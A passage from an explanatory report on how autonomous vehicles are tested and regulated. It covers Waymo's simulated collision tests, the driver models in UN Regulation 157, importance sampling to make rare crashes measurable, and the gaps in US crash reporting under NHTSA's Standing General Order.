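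Even a concrete scenario can end differently from one run to the next. On a track, the dummy may start a few hundredths of a second late. In Waymo's simulator, the parts of the driving software can receive one another's messages in a different order. Waymo ran its whole set of tests about ten times with the same software, and in 95% of comparisons the collision score for a group of scenarios shifted by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. Without such repeats, an engineer could mistake a random shift for an improvement. Repeats can't replace varied scenarios, though, because even a hundred runs past the same van provide very little evidence about how the system would handle other vans.

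### Choosing a comparison

The experiment with the sun compares a car with itself. To judge whether the car drives well enough, testers need an outside standard.

An earlier version of the software is the easiest baseline to use, because both versions can face identical scenarios. The comparison shows whether the new version is better, but both may be unsafe. Collision counts also need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. Engineers found that it braked hard and early where the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and changed nothing. That judgement may well have been right, and the release still met the standard Waymo had set beforehand, but good experimental design tries to prevent people from explaining away unwelcome results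 after seeing them.

Regulators and customers would learn more from a comparison with a rival's system. Testers need only the rival's car to do this on a track, but in simulation they need its software, which competitors have little reason to share.

A third option is a mathematical model of a human driver, which can face thousands of dangerous scenarios without anyone getting hurt. Waymo's model represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. It calculates the reaction from how long the surprise takes to unfold, for example from a car's first drift to an obvious lane change:

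response time = a + b × unfolding time

Waymo's researchers fitted the model to recorded human reactions. A smaller *a* makes the imaginary driver react faster, and Waymo sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists by using a smaller value. Waymo then runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts the best result. The imaginary driver is a harder standard than the average person because it is always attentive and chooses with hindsight, which no real driver can do.

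### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

Waymo used this model before it began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Engineers ran the software through more than 13,000 simulated scenarios in which another road user did something surprising. That road user was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of the scenarios and a vehicle in the rest. For many scenarios, staff had acted out a safe version on a closed track and recorded the sensor data. Engineers could then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation until a collision was likely.

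Waymo counted collisions and "serious injury events", which were impacts with a predicted probability of serious injury above 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passed the test, which required it to do at least as well as the model driver on both counts within the groups, for vehicles overall, and for pedestrians and cyclists overall. Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with pedestrians.

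Waymo also checked the simulations and the choice of scenarios. For each launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and it requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. To check the scenarios, engineers reviewed 419 cases from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo added new scenarios for the 106 cases that the existing ones did not cover. Kusano and colleagues stress that most cases were already covered, but about a quarter were not, which is a large gap for such a big collection, and Waymo found it only through road testing.

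The 2022 paper is more useful as an account of a method than as proof of safety. Waymo chose the scenarios, built the model driver and judged the result, and did not publish the number of collisions for either the self-driving car or the model driver. The tests exclude sensor failures and conflicts that the self-driving car starts, which Waymo assesses separately. They also do not yield a crash rate, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

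A smaller study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the driver who had to respond with Waymo's software. The software avoided 12 of 16 collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the attentive-driver model avoided 10 and cut the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be due to chance. The 84% figure already appears in the 2022 paper, so the study probably describes software that is several years old.

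### The pass-or-fail tests of UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2020, covers systems that take over the driving, including lane keeping, for part of a motorway trip. Inspectors conduct or witness a minimum list of track tests. The car has to stay in its lane, avoid a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, and cope with a car ahead that brakes hard and another that cuts in. The regulation also requires a drive on public roads, typically at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is meant for free-flowing traffic, at least ten hours in that.

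These tests check whether the car meets a requirement at chosen points, while an experiment estimates how its behaviour changes between them. A pass-or-fail result does not show how near a passing car came to failing, or whether the sun or the van caused a failure. The road drive is also far too short to prove reliability. By the 3/r rule, 15 hours without a failure support only the claim that the car fails less than once in five hours. Inspectors therefore rely heavily on an audit of the manufacturer's design and safety processes, and use the drives to check it.

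Some cut-ins are so sudden that no driver could avoid a collision. To help inspectors decide which cut-ins a "competent and careful" driver could have avoided, the regulation provides two driver models. In the first, the driver notices a car in the next lane only when it has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the lane's centre, then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. In the second, the driver predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk.

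In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared both models with real people. They took 38 near misses from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving, removed each driver's braking from the recording, and let the models respond instead. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

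| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In the three crashes, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the first model still waited its usual 1.15 seconds. The second model once braked for a car two lanes away. An inspector using the first model could excuse collisions that ordinary people had avoided, while the second could lead an inspector to blame a car for collisions that no human would have prevented. The sample is small and covers only cut-ins, but Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were average drivers at best, which makes the first model's late braking look worse.

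The same UN forum adopted rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They require evidence from simulation, tracks and roads, and performance at least equal to a competent human driver's, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they define the competent driver, without presuming that any approach is better than another. That flexibility is understandable because the two earlier models differ so much, but it also means that two cars could pass under very different definitions of a competent driver.

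### Tuning to the test

Even honest developers who know the test can improve their score without making the car much safer. Suppose a company writes 20 versions of its software, each of which truly fails in 10% of scenarios, and tests them all on the same 400 scenarios. If their failures are independent, the best version will appear to fail in only about 7%, by luck. On new scenarios, it would fail in about 10%.

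Regulation 157 reduces this risk by letting the authority choose the exact speeds and distances, and by applying its requirements across the car's whole operating range. Waymo keeps a fixed set of scenarios to compare releases, and its engineers can also use the set to try out changes during development. Using the same set for both is efficient, but it makes a good final score less convincing. A separate set that developers never see would help if testers seldom used it, since developers can learn a little about its contents from each published score.

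### Experiments on fleets in use

Web companies routinely give a new version of a page to some users and compare them with the rest. In *Continuous Experimentation and the Cyber-Physical Systems challenge*, Giaimo, Andrade and Berger (2020) describe the same procedure for vehicles. A company selects part of its fleet and divides it into groups. One group keeps the existing software as a control, while the others receive different variants. The company collects the results and installs the best variant across the fleet. The researchers searched the literature in 2019, found that only eight of 403 publications met their criteria, and concluded that the field was immature.

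Giaimo and colleagues mention dividing vehicles by location or time of day. Random assignment is better for comparing safety, because otherwise a difference between cities can look like a difference between programs. Crashes are still rare, though, and a company would need to record more than 600 across two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Most fleet experiments therefore have to use more common events, such as hard braking, whose link to injuries is less certain.

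Responsibility is harder to settle in an experiment on an autonomous system than in one on a web page. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A company that assigns software at random has also, in effect, chosen which streets get the worse version. Medical researchers justify random assignment by genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better, and they appoint independent monitors who can stop the trial. Both practices would suit vehicle fleets, as long as every variant had already passed the tests for release. An owner using driver assistance remains responsible while driving, so she needs to know that the car's behaviour has changed.

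A pedestrian crossing in front of an autonomous car can't consent to an experiment the way a passenger can. One way to avoid putting her at risk is to run the new software in the background, calculating what it would do while the old software drives. But once the two versions disagree, the recorded traffic no longer shows how the new version's choice would have turned out.

Silent running does not protect privacy, because the cameras still record faces, number plates and front doors. The volunteers in the American driving study had agreed to be filmed, but the people in other cars had not. A company can save only short clips around hard braking, but Olleja and colleagues point out that this tends to leave out events in which the driver never noticed the danger and avoided a crash by luck.

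## Making rare dangerous events frequent enough to measure

Collision-avoidance tests like Waymo's do not yield a crash rate. To get one, a tester could simulate ordinary traffic, run the driving software in it many times and count the crashes. But if the simulated traffic is realistic, dangerous events are as rare in it as on real roads.

Suppose that a self-driving car crashes in one simulated drive out of every million. If *P* is the true probability of a crash and the tester runs *n* drives, the estimate has a relative error, at 95% confidence, of about:

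±1.96 × √((1 − P)/(nP))

Reducing this error to 10% takes n = 1.96² × (1 − P)/(0.1² × P), or about 384 million drives, of which only about 384 would end in a crash. At a minute of computing per drive, one computer would need 730 years to run them all.

### Sampling from a more dangerous distribution

Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The tester makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than in reality, then counts each resulting crash as less than one. If the simulator produces a situation 1,000 times too often, a crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

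Let *x* be a situation, *p(x)* its natural probability and *q(x)* its probability in the test. After *n* runs, the estimate is:

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here c(xᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, and the ratio p/q is the weight. To find what one run contributes on average, multiply each situation's contribution by its probability in the test and add up the products:

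Σ q(x) × c(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ c(x) × p(x) = P

The *q* cancels, leaving the natural crash probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the test. The cancellation requires *q(x)* to be above zero for every situation that can lead to a crash in natural traffic.

In an invented example, other cars merge in front of a self-driving car in three ways. The last column gives the expected number of crashes in 10,000 runs.

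| Merge | Natural share (p) | Chance of a crash | Share of test runs (q) | Weight (p/q) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.899% | 0 | 20% | 4.99 | 0 |
| Tight | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 40% | 0.0025 | 2 |
| Reckless | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 40% | 0.000025 | 200 |

About 2% of the test runs end in a crash. The weighted estimate is (2 × 0.0025 + 200 × 0.000025)/10,000, or one in a million, which matches the true natural rate.

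Half of that estimate comes from two crashes. If chance produced four crashes in tight merges instead of two, the estimate would rise by 50%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 485,000 runs, roughly 800 times fewer than random simulation needs. The tester could halve that number by making 90% of the merges tight and 10% reckless, although only about a quarter as many runs would then end in a crash. A test that produces more crashes is therefore not always more efficient. This second design leaves out ordinary merges, which is safe only because they never cause crashes in the example, and a real tester could not be sure of that.

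### Training traffic to be dangerous at the right moment

During a drive, the surrounding drivers make hundreds of decisions. The drive's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for all of them, where p is a decision's probability in nature and q is its probability in the test. If the tester makes each of 100 decisions 10% less likely than in nature, the drive's weight is about 38,000. A few such drives can dominate the estimate. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions.

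In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues dealt with this by changing as few decisions as possible. They used recordings of ordinary driving from two University of Michigan programmes to build a simulator of natural traffic. Ten times a second, the simulator selects one of 33 manoeuvres for each background vehicle: a lane change to either side or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. The recordings determine the probability *p* of each manoeuvre in each situation.

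At every moment, a formula estimates whether a manoeuvre by any nearby vehicle could lead to a crash within about a second. If none could, all the vehicles drive naturally. Otherwise, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The other vehicles still drive naturally, so nearly all the ratios in the product equal exactly 1.

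Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward for a drive was:

r = −c × (p/q) × (p/q′)

Here *q* describes the traffic that the network would produce, and *q′* describes the traffic that supplied the training data. A drive without a crash receives a reward of zero, and a crash with a large weight receives a heavy penalty. Maximising the reward minimises the random error in the final estimate. The network is meant to provoke crashes, and the penalty pushes it to provoke more of those that were too rare under *q*.

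The training data came from traffic in which the chosen vehicle made the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time, regardless of what the network had learned. When Feng and colleagues let the network generate its own training data, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A network that generates its own data can avoid penalties by no longer provoking the crashes with large weights, which then disappear from the data.

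Finally, Feng and colleagues removed from training the moments when no manoeuvre by another vehicle could change the chance of a crash, and joined up the remaining ones. Such moments give no information about which manoeuvre to choose, but they add noise to the training signal. For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, this eliminated 95.7% of the drives and 99.78% of all moments. They proved that the deletion leaves the average training signal unchanged and reduces its noise. In a separate experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the same algorithm made no progress without the deletion.

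In the trained traffic, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 highway drives, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the natural rate of 1.58 per 10 million drives, and the mix of crash types and impact speeds also agreed. Feng and colleagues could check this against 234 million drives they had simulated in natural traffic, which would include about 37 crashes at that rate.

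### A real car in simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues then used the method on a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving program Autoware. It drove around a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and through the streets of Mcity. No other vehicles were on the track. A computer received the car's position by radio, simulated the surrounding traffic and sent back the positions of the virtual cars, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln physically braked and swerved, but its collisions were with virtual cars and caused no damage.

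The speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times refers to the number of test runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million runs | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
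| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Reducing the error to 10% at 95% confidence would take about 13 times as many runs in both kinds of traffic, so the ratios would stay the same. The ratios leave out the work of collecting driving data and training the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the saving as a factor of 1,000 in its headline but as 99.99% of test miles, a factor of 10,000, in its text.

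The speed-ups above 100,000 come only from the track tests, where Feng and colleagues used a simpler model of natural traffic. With the detailed model, they would still have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The track tests show that the method works with a real car, but their crash rates apply to simplified traffic. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 is the better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic. The tests also provide little evidence about the car's cameras and lidar, because the car received the virtual cars' positions by radio.

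### When the traffic model is wrong

Weighting corrects for the difference between *q* and *p*, but not for any difference between *p* and real traffic. Simulated crashes depend on the model's rarest behaviour, for which recordings contain the least data.

In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to recordings from German motorways. The model predicts each driver's next acceleration and adds a random deviation. When the deviations were drawn from a normal distribution, a common choice, simulated drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the real rate of about two crashes per million miles, they would have had about 70. Across several sets of recordings, deviations larger than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts.

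A distribution in which extreme deviations are more common than in the normal distribution gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, which Chen and colleagues found statistically consistent with the real rate. Judging by the test statistic they report, that figure comes from only about four crashes, so the evidence for this distribution is much weaker than the evidence against the normal one.

Other simulators produce far too many crashes. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five junctions in Leeds with a traffic model trained on more than 1,000 hours of recordings. The simulated crashes scaled up to between 0 and 47,304 a year per junction, whereas police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67. Each simulation covered only five hours, so even one crash scales up to 1,752 a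 year, and the zeros are weak evidence of a low crash rate. But the highest figure corresponds to 27 crashes in five hours, which chance cannot explain.

The model's near misses were more realistic than its crashes. The Leeds researchers fitted a statistical curve to how close the simulated vehicles came to colliding, and extended it to estimate how often they would collide. These estimates fell within the margin of error of the police figures at all five junctions, but at only three when the researchers pooled the repeated simulations. The margins were wide, running from 0.21 to 2.92 for a junction with one crash a year.

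Simulated crashes can unfold unrealistically even when they occur at the right frequency. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), vehicles in generated crashes may keep driving aggressively where a real driver would brake in an emergency. The paper proposes guiding the simulation with records of real crashes to correct this.

The Michigan group now also uses crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which human drivers make mistakes, such as briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjust how common each kind of mistake is until the mix of crashes resembles the real one. *Part II* (2026), by the same group, reports 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers at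 Mcity, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Since the group tuned the simulator to crash statistics, this agreement is weak evidence that it would predict crashes it was not tuned to. The agreement also doesn't establish that the simulated drivers react realistically to a car that drives unlike a human.

The group then ran a newer version of Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier test with the same simulator, reported in *TeraSim* (2025), had found 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, or 2,000 times the human rate. Most of the drop in the multiple comes from a change in the human baseline, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier test. In both tests, the software received the exact positions of other vehicles, so mistakes in perception could not cause crashes.

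Autoware was an easy case because it crashed about every 330 miles, often enough that random simulation would also have worked. But the test exposed a fault the testers had not known to look for. If another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it.

Testers can calculate *p* exactly for some AI systems. If an AI model assigns a probability to each possible action and chooses at random according to those probabilities, a tester with access to the model can use them to calculate *p*. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) create *q* by altering the model's internal numbers until a rare event becomes common. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event for which they had independent probability estimates,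 some as low as one in a billion. The method covers only the randomness in the AI's own actions, so a tester would still need a realistic model of the people and systems the AI deals with.

### When the test misses a kind of failure

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in most tests if *q* makes an important kind of crash too rare. In the highway test by Feng and colleagues, the average crash had a weight of about 1/20,000. Suppose the software also had a fault that caused crashes at moments the danger formula rated as harmless. The test leaves traffic natural at those moments, so each such crash would have a weight of about 1 and count as much as 20,000 average ones.

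If this fault caused a crash once in a million drives, the true crash rate would be about seven times the rate from the other crashes alone. Yet a test of 91,000 drives would miss the fault nine times out of ten, and its margin of error would not reflect the omission. When a test did catch the fault, a single crash would raise the estimate about 70-fold, to roughly ten times the true rate.

The Michigan group's 2026 method judges which moments are dangerous by using a model of a human driver as a stand-in for the car under test. That should work well for sudden cut-ins, which are difficult for anyone, but less well for mistakes that only software makes, which are plausible.

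A tester can at least check whether a few crashes dominate the result, by calculating an effective number of crashes from their weights *w*:

(Σw)²/Σw²

In the example with the three kinds of merge, the 202 crashes have an effective number of about eight, meaning that the margin of error is as wide as it would be with eight crashes of equal weight. A low effective number is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but the estimate can also be wrong when the number is high, because the formula cannot account for a kind of crash that never occurred in the test.

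Limiting the weights is hard because, as *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out, a limit on the ratio p/q at each step does not limit the product over a whole drive. Testers can also build *q* from several simpler distributions, which can each cover a different group of failures. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) applies such a mixture to a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. A mixture still helps only with failures that the tester's search has reached.

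### Finding failures without estimating a rate

Engineers who want to fix a system may care more about how it crashes than how often. They can use an adversarial search, in which a program looks for conditions that make the system fail and learns from each attempt. The search needs no weights, but the share of attempts that end in failure depends on how good the search is as well as how safe the system is.

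In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle merges in front of the truck while the search program adds errors to the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. They compared random errors with two kinds of search.

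Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning. The program earns more reward for causing a collision, for coming close to one and for using plausible errors. Another method starts with random sequences of errors and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It trains a generative model on those, uses the model to produce new sequences and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
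|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Generative model | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The truck crashes in far fewer than 94.6% of merges. By the 3/r rule, the random runs suggest a rate below about one in 670 for this merge and this level of measurement error, and it could be far lower. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same failure repeatedly, using less plausible errors. The generative model found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

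They assumed the sensor's errors instead of measuring those of a real sensor. The assumed errors along the road had a standard deviation of one metre plus 2% of the distance, as an upper limit for an acceptable sensor. Even a correctly weighted estimate would therefore give the crash rate with that imaginary sensor. This matters less for debugging. The recurring error patterns they extracted from the collisions caused new collisions in every scenario they tried, so engineers can use those patterns to check a repair.

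A search can also help a tester choose *q*. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a method that predicts how likely each starting situation is to end in failure. It draws situations at their natural frequency, keeps each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weights the failures to correct for this selection. The same rule favours tight merges over reckless ones in the earlier example. How much the method reduces testing depends on the predictions, and if the predicted risk of a dangerous situation is close to zero, the test will seldom include it.

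## How compulsory crash reporting works and what it misses

To check simulated crashes, testers need a record of real ones. In the United States, much of that record comes from the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued the order to help it find defects. For example, crash reports prompted NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's driver assistance system fails to detect when poor visibility impairs it, and so fails to warn the driver. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

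NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules and took effect on 16 June 2025. It binds 106 named manufacturers, suppliers and operators, but not private owners or dealers. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which controls steering and speed at the same time. It does not cover cars that have only automatic emergency braking.

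### One crash, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi brakes sharply for a plastic bag on Tuesday 8 September 2026. The robotaxi hits nothing, but the van behind it swerves into a parked car and the van's air bag inflates.

1. The robotaxi still counts as involved in the crash. The order includes any vehicle that contributed to another vehicle's impact, or allegedly did, by braking, steering or accelerating.
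2. Suppose that a safety driver took over 12 seconds before the impact. The automated system still counts as engaged, because it was driving within the 30 seconds before the crash. Even a failed attempt to switch it on during those 30 seconds would count.
3. The air bag puts the crash on the five-day track, although it was in the van. The company learned of the crash the same day, so its report is due by Sunday 13 September. Weekends do not extend this deadline.
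4. An employee fills in an online form. Its fields include the vehicle, the automation version, the road surface, the vehicle's movement before the crash, the damage, the worst alleged injury and whether the car was within its operating domain. The form also asks for a narrative of what happened.
5. On 22 September, the company hears that an ambulance took the van's driver to hospital. The worst alleged injury is one of nine fields that companies must keep up to date, so a revised report is due by 15 October.
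6. NHTSA adds the report to data files that it publishes monthly. It removes personal information, the day of the crash, the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and anything the company has claimed as confidential.

A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

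If the air bag had not inflated and nobody had needed a hospital or a tow truck, the company would have reported the crash on the slower monthly schedule if the damage was likely to exceed $1,000. With less damage, it would not have had to report the crash at all, because the robotaxi hit nothing and was not the only vehicle involved.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
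|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, inflated air bag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
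| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

### What the 2025 amendment dropped

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and then ten days to send an update. They complained that this kept staff on call through weekends and holidays. In its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA concedes that it often did not follow up for several days anyway, and says that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

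The amendment also ended duplicate reports, in which a car's manufacturer and its operator both described the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and the form has fewer fields. These changes probably removed little evidence.

Two other changes removed actual crashes from the record. A tow-away no longer triggers a report if the car had only driver assistance. The $1,000 threshold is also new; companies previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. NHTSA introduced it mainly to exclude cases in which another vehicle bumped a stationary automated car. After reading thousands of reports, the agency considers such minor collisions less likely to reveal anything it can act on. Comparisons of crash counts from before and after June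 2025 have to account for both changes.

NHTSA estimates that annual paperwork has fallen 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208. About 5,600 of the hours saved come from abolishing whole categories of paperwork. The amendment does not account for all of the rest, because NHTSA also expects companies with five years' practice to work faster. The new total is based on 9,574 reports and updates a year at about two hours each, which would cost companies roughly $2.4 million in staff time.

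### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

The deadlines run from the day a company has "notice" of a crash, which may be long after the crash itself. Notice means information from any source and in any form, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's phone call. The information counts even if the company has not verified it, so a company cannot delay reporting until it finishes its own investigation.

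However, the order does not require companies to find out about crashes. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash at once, because they run the cars themselves and the cars transmit detailed data. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and many of these cars send their manufacturers little or no data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that some crashes may be missing for this reason.

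The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, describes two fatal crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. On 24 February 2024, one of these cars hit a stationary car in San Antonio at about 75 miles per hour, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later, another hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72 miles per hour and pushed it into a second one, killing two people. The investigators found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before either impact.

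Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators asked about it. Ford then reported both to NHTSA. The reporting period starts when a company learns of a crash, so these delays did not count toward the deadline.

Both cars sent data to Ford, but Ford had not designed its data collection to detect crashes, and the data did not show whether an air bag had inflated. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before the impact. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency system called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

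Differences in how manufacturers learn of crashes probably have a large effect on the national figures. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving driver assistance, about 85% of the total. Ford submitted 35, and nine manufacturers submitted fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford listed transmitted data as the source for only two, and in one of those, according to the description, the driver had told the company.

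Tesla may report more crashes than other manufacturers because its drivers use its driver-assistance system more, or because the system crashes more often. Such systems are also common elsewhere. In the 2023 model year, more than half of the new vehicles from nine other large manufacturers could steer and control speed together. The NTSB concluded that crashes are likely to be underreported, but the reports don't show how many are missing. A manufacturer that improves its crash detection will also report more crashes and therefore look more dangerous.

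Ford blamed alcohol rather than BlueCruise, and its spokesperson told WardsAuto that the NTSB had found no defects or equipment failures in the system. Even if Ford is right about the cause, that doesn't explain why it took weeks to learn of three deaths. Regulators looking for patterns need to know about crashes before anyone has decided who caused them.

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. It also asked for recorders that store whether the driver assistance was available, whether it was on and what warnings it gave. NHTSA had planned to propose additional recording requirements for these cars but dropped the plan in 2025.

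Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* suggests instead that manufacturers technically able to receive data from their cars should have to check that data for crashes. This could work sooner than the NTSB's proposal because it would apply to cars already on the road, but it might encourage manufacturers to avoid building that ability. The NTSB's proposal would remove that incentive, but only for new cars. In May 2026, NHTSA left the notice rule unchanged.

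### The fields that companies may withhold

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the published files as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative. NHTSA still receives all three. Without the version, outsiders cannot tell whether a crash happened before or after an update meant to fix the fault, and without the operating domain field they cannot tell whether the system failed in conditions its designers had planned for.

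The order requires companies to bracket only the specific words in the narrative that they consider confidential, and to justify each claim in a separate request. But NHTSA withholds the bracketed words until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a company that brackets its whole narrative can keep it secret for months.

Tesla did this with every report on its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, for most of a year. It was the only operator of automated driving systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. While the narratives were secret, Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, could report how often the cars crashed but few of the circumstances. In May 2026, Tesla's narratives appeared in the public files. They cover 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with an employee in the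 car as a safety monitor:

| What happened, according to Tesla | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the stationary Tesla | 6 |
| Another vehicle ran into the Tesla while it was moving slowly | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla's path | 1 |
| The automated system hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote human operator hit an object | 2 |

The two crashes in the last row best show what a narrative adds. In July 2025, a Tesla hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. The other fields alone make this look like an ordinary failure of the automated system, but the system had stopped at the side of the street and would not move on. The safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove the car "up the curb", according to the report as quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026, another remote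 operator drove into a construction barricade. Under the 30-second rule, a system that has just handed over to a person still counts as engaged.

An engineer would need to find out why the car got stuck, what the operator could see and how quickly the car responded to remote commands. Better obstacle detection in the automated system might not have prevented either crash. It could more plausibly have helped in the six crashes in which the car hit something while the system was driving, including a chain, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole, although one of those crashes followed a puncture.

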